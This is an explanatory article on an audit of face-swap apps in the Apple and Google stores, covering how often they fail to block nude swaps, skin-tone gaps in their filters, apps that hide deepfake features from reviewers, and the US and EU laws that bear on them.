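The researchers searched both stores for "face swap", ignored sponsored results and collected 420 apps. They excluded 265 of them. Of these, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 could only put a face into pictures supplied by the developer, and 33 handled only video, live camera footage or group photographs. The other 100 had disappeared from the store, did not work, were not in English or did not run on the test devices. The remaining 155 apps, 85 for iOS and 70 for Android, let users choose both the source face and the target image. Many charged for this, and the researchers spent $1,057 on subscriptions and credits.

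Each test combined a clothed portrait with a picture of a standing nude person. The four pairs covered a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned woman, a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man. The testers used only the apps' interfaces and uploaded the pictures unaltered.

When an app failed to produce a swap, a filter might have blocked it or the app might have malfunctioned. If the error message did not mention the content, the testers tried again with only clothed pictures. If that swap worked, they counted the nude one as blocked. If it failed too, they excluded the app. Reuters had no such comparison to help interpret Grok's generic error messages.

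All the test pictures were AI-generated. Daffalla and colleagues decided against openly licensed nude photographs because the people in them had not agreed to a face swap. They also considered paying models for permission, but a model short of money might accept despite misgivings, and nobody could control what the app developers would do with the pictures afterwards. Synthetic pictures put no particular person at risk as long as they do not resemble a real person, which the researchers planned to check with reverse image searches. They acknowledge that the image generators were probably trained on explicit images collected without consent.

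### Three groups of apps

| Result for the four nude swaps | iOS | Android | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App made all four | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| App blocked some | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| App blocked all four | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |

Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but did not enforce the warning, and made the swap anyway. Because the testers were going to continue regardless, this result does not rule out that warnings deter some users.

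An abuser who meets a refusal can try another app. Someone picking at random from the audited apps would have a 70% chance of finding one with no working filter on the first try, 91% within two tries and 97% within three. If the stores removed so many unsafe apps that only one in ten of those left was unsafe, someone willing to install ten would still have a 65% chance of finding one. Removing or fixing most of the unsafe apps would therefore protect potential victims less than the drop from 70% to 10% suggests, although it would make abuse slower and more expensive.

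An app that blocked all four swaps may still have a poor filter. A filter that misses one nude picture in five would pass this test about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The audit did not measure false positives, so some of these 30 apps may also reject beach photographs.

The 50 apps that accept only a source face have a different safeguard. The developer supplies every target image, so the user cannot provide a nude one. Daffalla and colleagues found no nudes among these images, but 22 of the apps had sexually suggestive ones, in categories such as "bikini" or "hot girls". This design gives users much less control over the result and makes the developer directly responsible for every target image in the app.

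### Nudity filters and skin tone

The apps that refused often described the uploaded nude picture as inappropriate or illegal, so they apparently checked the target image before running the generator. These input filters worked better for some people than for others. Among the 46 apps that blocked at least one swap, the number that let each pair through was as follows.

| Pair | Apps that made the swap, out of 46 |
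|---|---|
| Woman with light skin | 4 |
| Woman with dark skin | 7 |
| Man with light skin | 6 |
| Man with dark skin | 8 |

These apps let through 25 of 184 swaps, or about one in seven. Half of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. The most popular app in the audit, with over 100 million installations on Android alone, was one of them. It blocked every pair except the one of the man with dark skin.

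Another three apps failed only on people with light skin. If skin tone made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The audit also used only one pair for each combination of sex and skin tone, so a filter may have missed the man with dark skin because of his pose or the lighting. By itself, the audit is weak evidence of a bias, but it agrees with the earlier research on nudity detectors that led the team to vary skin tone.

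One likely cause is the training data. If a classifier was trained on few nude pictures of people with dark skin, it may give such pictures lower scores, and more of them will fall below the threshold. A developer could easily overlook the difference. If a filter misses 5% of nude pictures of people with light skin and 15% of nude pictures of people with dark skin, and 90% of the test pictures show light skin, its overall miss rate is only 6%.

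Adding the missing kinds of picture to the training data is a better remedy than lowering the threshold for everyone. The developer then has to measure each group's misses separately, using far more than one picture per group.

### What the store page reveals

Daffalla and colleagues looked for signs in the store that would let Apple and Google identify unsafe apps without testing them, and found hardly any.

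Popular apps might be safer because the stores watch them more closely, or less safe because people want apps without restrictions. On Android, installations had no visible relation to safety. Apple does not publish installations, so the researchers used the number of ratings instead. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* of about 0.06), so a larger study might still find a connection on iOS.

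None of the 155 app descriptions mentioned nudity or undressing people. They advertised the apps for making jokes and memes, and 45 encouraged users to swap faces with friends, relatives or other people they knew. The uses a description promoted had no statistically significant link with the app's safety.

The terms of service were no more informative. Only 106 apps had any. Of the 52 whose terms barred users from explicit or obscene content, 36 made all four nude swaps, and those 36 were a third of the unsafe apps. Just under a quarter of both the safe and the unsafe apps had terms that required consent from the person pictured.

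Price may be an exception. Users had to pay for face swaps in 61 of the 109 unsafe apps, but in only 9 of the 30 safe ones. The researchers do not report a statistical test, but a difference this large would be unusual by chance alone. Price could help a store decide which apps to test first, although 48 of the unsafe apps offered face swaps for free.

Better signs may exist outside the stores. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used*, many developers keep their store descriptions tame but advertise on pornographic websites and social media to people looking for sexual fakes. Indicator also reports that people downloaded the unsafe apps almost 60 million times from Google Play. That figure doesn't measure abuse, since most of these people presumably wanted a funny picture.

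### Processing on the developer's server

Daffalla and colleagues found that, of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 sent it to a server and 17 processed it on the user's phone. They had expected most apps to make the swap on the phone, since a developer who never receives the pictures bears less responsibility for them. One app's tutorial included assurances that the app would not judge users and that all processing happened on their device. The figures come from a language model's analysis of the policies, not from measurements of what the apps transmitted.

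If the policies are accurate, most of these developers cannot blame a missing filter on someone altering their software, because their own computers receive the nude picture and the portrait and make the swap. They could add a filter that users cannot remove, so the lack of one is usually the developer's choice, or at least neglect.

The privacy policies of 34 unsafe apps allowed the companies to keep face data for some time or indefinitely. These companies may therefore hold sexual images of a victim even if the users who requested the images delete their copies.

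However, an app store that tests an app only before publication would miss later changes to a filter that runs on the developer's server. The developer could run a strict filter during the review and switch it off the next day without submitting a new version.

### Limits of the audit

The audit's headline figure of 70% is the unsafe share of apps that let the user choose both pictures, not of all apps that the stores list under "face swap". Including the 50 apps with fixed target images, and counting them as not unsafe, lowers the share to 53%. The stores probably contain more unsafe apps than the 109 the researchers found, because the audit did not test apps that only swap faces in video or live footage. The researchers also used a single search term, which may have worked better in one store than in the other.

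The synthetic pictures may have affected the results in either direction. An app that recognised them as AI-generated might have treated them more leniently because they showed nobody real, or more strictly. A nudity classifier trained on photographs might also miss synthetic nudes. That could explain some failures of the 16 partly safe apps, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 109 apps that let through all four photorealistic nudes.

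The pictures were also fairly easy to classify, since each showed one nude person at full length. To spare themselves, the testers avoided pictures of sex acts, which a filter might catch more often. They also did not try dark, cropped or partly covered nudes, which a filter might miss. An audit that included these nudes would probably find that fewer than 30 apps block everything.

### Google's rule and Apple's

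Google Play's policy on AI-generated content requires apps to prevent users from generating material the store forbids. In practice, a face-swap app that accepts any two pictures needs a filter to comply. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* notes that Google also bans apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer labels them as pranks or entertainment.

When the audit appeared, Apple had no comparable rule about what users could generate. Its guidelines prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and "just plain creepy" content in apps. Daffalla and colleagues argue that these guidelines covered an app's own content but not the potential misuse of an innocent-looking app.

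They suggest that this difference in policy may explain why 80% of the iOS apps were unsafe, compared with 58.6% of the Android apps. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two stores also offered different apps from different developers. Comparing only apps available in both stores would be a better test. If the same developer filtered nudity on Android but not on iOS, Google's policy would be the obvious explanation.

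Even if the policy helped, 41 of 70 Android apps still did what it forbids. A written requirement evidently achieves little unless the store tests whether apps meet it. The audit needed at most 620 nude swaps and about $1,000 in fees, which would be trivial for Apple or Google. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of image apps. The stores would have to vary the pictures and keep them secret, since a developer who knew them could pass by blocking only those.

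Apple changed its guidelines on October 16, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that the new text differs from Apple's announcement. According to the announcement, guideline 1.2, on user-generated content, now requires apps to "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images. The guideline itself only adds such imagery to a list of problems that these apps face. It then repeats four existing requirements: a way to filter objectionable material before users post it, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details.

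Apple wrote its guideline's filtering requirement for social networks. A typical face-swap app gives the picture only to the person who asked for it, so its developer could argue that nobody posts anything and the requirement does not apply. Apple could reasonably answer that the guideline now explicitly covers "AI content creation apps". Google's requirement is easier to apply to a face swap because it concerns what the app generates rather than what users publish.

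The other important change is guideline 2.5.19, which forbids "bait-and-switch" apps that hide their real purpose during review and reveal it after approval. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that developers who break this rule can lose the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme. Apple acknowledges in its announcement that its guidelines already prohibited both nudification apps and hidden features.

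Most of the 109 unsafe apps offered face swaps, as advertised, and did not check the pictures. Guideline 2.5.19 does not affect them, so any improvement would have to come from Apple's enforcement of guideline 1.2. The audit took place before the changes, so it cannot show whether they helped.

Age ratings are another weak point. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, set up four store accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds and downloaded 135 apps that could undress people or put faces on nude bodies. Two of the accounts, one Apple and one Google, had parental controls, but the group could still download 24 of the apps on the Apple account and 51 on the Google account. The stores largely let developers choose the age rating, and many of these apps were rated as suitable for teenagers. The parental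 controls relied on that rating, so the downloads did not require a parent's approval.

The stores' search functions also lead people to such apps. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could show women nude or scantily dressed. Both stores also displayed ads for nudify apps in some results. Apple and Google could stop selling ads for these search terms without examining any apps.

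### Apps that show reviewers something else

Review before publication works even less well when a developer tries to deceive the reviewer. In November 2026, AI Forensics, the watchdog behind the study of Hugging Face, published *Advertised by Design*, a report by Paul Bouchaud on a network of apps disguised as everyday tools. Bouchaud traced 444 app records through website settings and advertisements. According to a Taiwanese news article on the findings, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), 27 of the apps were available on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on September 11.

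People who installed one of the apps directly from the store saw only ordinary functions, such as hairstyles and outfits. Those who came through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could get a different interface, loaded from a website, for making sexual images from an uploaded photograph. Since January 2026, Meta had carried more than 84,000 advertisements that matched the network's pattern.

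WIRED investigated the same network. In passages quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), Bouchaud explains that each newly installed app contacted a server that determined whether the app showed its explicit version. Bouchaud could not establish all the conditions, but one seemed to be that the user had clicked on an advertisement. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week, and its ready-made scenes included rape.

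The 27 Android apps had more than 350,000 downloads in total, and many were rated suitable for all ages, according to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). Google had already removed most of them when WIRED asked about the network. Apple removed 19 apps after the reporters sent it details. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and barred 209 apps from advertising. WIRED still saw similar apps and advertisements appearing as it finished its investigation.

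Apple's spokesperson told WIRED that the apps had complied with the rules during review and that the developers had later replaced the content of the websites the apps loaded. This differs somewhat from Bouchaud's account in a way that affects the remedy. If a developer changes a website for everybody, Apple can detect the change by reopening the app a month later. But if a server chooses a version for each user, a reviewer who installs the app from the store may see pet portraits every time, so Apple would have to install it by clicking on the advertisement, as a customer does. Each explanation may be true of some apps.

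The May audit would probably have missed these apps too. Its testers searched for "face swap" and installed what they found directly from the store, so an app like the one Bouchaud examined would have shown them only its harmless features, if it appeared in the results at all. The audit and *Advertised by Design* therefore describe separate problems. Testing with nude pictures can find an app that lacks a filter, but a hidden generator is easier to find by starting from the advertisements and shared websites, as Bouchaud did.

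Tsai, a Mac developer who writes about the App Store, thinks that review before publication cannot stop bait-and-switch apps and Apple can only act afterwards. Events since October support this. In late November, a security researcher found 19 apps that Apple had approved as harmless tools, including a shop ledger. When opened, they imitated Meta's advertising software and took over the user's Facebook session. Tsai (2026) adds in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* that the researcher had reported the same scheme to Apple in July 2025. The new apps all came out within 12 days, more than a month after Apple announced guideline 2.5.19, and Apple removed them the day after the researcher published the findings. These apps did not involve face swaps, but they used the same kind of deception.

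Stricter enforcement also produces false positives. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review and wrote many of its guidelines, says he kept them vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He says that since about the middle of 2026, reviewers have closed developers' accounts for dishonesty without naming the app or the offence. He describes an AI photo app developer who lost an account this way and who, he believes, had done none of the things Apple listed. Requiring apps to block nudity in a specified type of test would be fairer to honest developers, because they could check their own apps before submitting them.

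### Laws on images and laws on tools

The main US law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to share non-consensual intimate images, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that the removal duty applies to services where users share content, such as social networks. The duty probably doesn't apply to app stores, which offer the programs but don't host the pictures, or to the apps in the audit, which made pictures but gave users no place to share them.

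Under the Act, a pupil who makes a nude face swap of a classmate and sends it round the school can be punished, and a social network can be required to delete the picture. The Act does not require the app that made the picture to add a filter.

In spring 2026, European Union negotiators reached a provisional deal to amend the AI Act. According to Daffalla and colleagues, the deal would ban nudification apps, as well as other AI apps that lack safety measures to prevent non-consensual sexual images. The second ban matters most for face swaps because it would cover apps that never mention nudity. Under such a rule, the developers of the 109 unsafe apps would have to add a filter or leave the European market.

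The 16 partly safe apps are harder to judge because they have a safety measure that sometimes fails. A law that requires only a filter would allow a very bad one, while a law that requires complete prevention would ban every app, since no classifier is perfect. Regulators would have to set a maximum miss rate, specify the test pictures and decide whether the limit applies to the average or to each skin tone and sex separately.

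In April 2026, Minnesota became the first US state to pass a ban on nudification apps. Daffalla and colleagues expected it to become a test case for whether such bans survive in court. Which apps such a ban covers depends on whether the law defines them by their advertising or by what they can do. None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudification, so a definition based on them would have missed all 109 unsafe apps.

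### Free speech and liability

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most sexual images of adults, unless they meet the narrow legal definition of obscenity. Daffalla and colleagues warn that courts might therefore strike down a ban on software that makes nude images, or even a law that requires filters in certain kinds of apps. The objection has some force, because a nudity filter that blocks an abuser's picture of a colleague also blocks a model editing her own photographs and an artist working with invented people.

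Lawmakers could narrow the rule in response. The harm comes from using a real person's likeness without consent, so a law could let an app make nude images if it verifies that the person in the picture agrees. ByteDance's liveness check shows that this is technically possible. Verification would burden lawful users, who would have to give face data to the developer of an erotic app. But a judge might accept this rule more readily than a general ban on nudity, since adults could still make lawful pictures.

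Another answer is to rely on the app stores, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Apple, for example, has long banned pornography from its store without a law. This approach avoids the constitutional question but gives two companies control over what most phone owners can install, including lawful adult apps. It also depends on the companies' enforcement, which missed 109 of the 155 apps.

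Developers can raise a second objection, that the user is responsible because the user chose both pictures and the app only combined them. A company that sells a photo editor is not normally to blame for what a customer does with it, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

Daffalla and colleagues reply that a service can lose this protection if it materially contributes to the illegal content. They cite a case in which a court denied immunity to Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates, because it had required users to state preferences about characteristics that housing law protects, such as sex and sexual orientation. They argue by analogy that an app could lose its immunity if it has no safeguards and its design or marketing also encourages sexual fakes.

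The analogy is imperfect because Roommates.com forced users to answer its questions, whereas a face-swap app does not force anyone to upload a nude. The argument would also not apply to every unsafe app, because it requires encouragement as well as a missing filter. The store descriptions contain no encouragement, so a claimant would need other evidence, such as the tutorial containing a promise not to judge or the advertisements on pornographic websites that Indicator describes. Server processing helps the claimant because these developers' own computers make the picture, whereas a forum stores one that somebody else has made.

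Winning a case may not be enough, because most of the developers are outside the United States. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from American developers, while 23 came from India and China, and five each from Vietnam, Hong Kong and Singapore. An American victim would find it hard to collect damages from a small company in any of these places, and a developer who loses one app can publish another under a new name.

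Apple and Google are easier to reach, and they have a financial interest in these apps. In July 2026, San Francisco sent letters demanding that both companies remove nudify apps. The city's attorney believes the companies have collected millions in fees from such apps, according to MacRumors (2026). Google replied that it had already deleted hundreds of apps with such features, including the five named in the letters. Section 230 probably protects the stores even better than it protects the developers, because the stores neither make nor host the pictures, so for now the pressure on them is mostly political.

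The law may even discourage the app stores from testing. To find out whether an app blocks nudity, a tester has to try to make a nude image, and a company's lawyers may worry about the TAKE IT DOWN Act even if the people in the test images do not exist. Daffalla and colleagues ask lawmakers to explicitly exempt good-faith tests that use AI-generated images. This modest change would avoid both objections, because it bans no software and restricts nobody's speech, and it would remove one reason for Apple and Google not to run the tests themselves.
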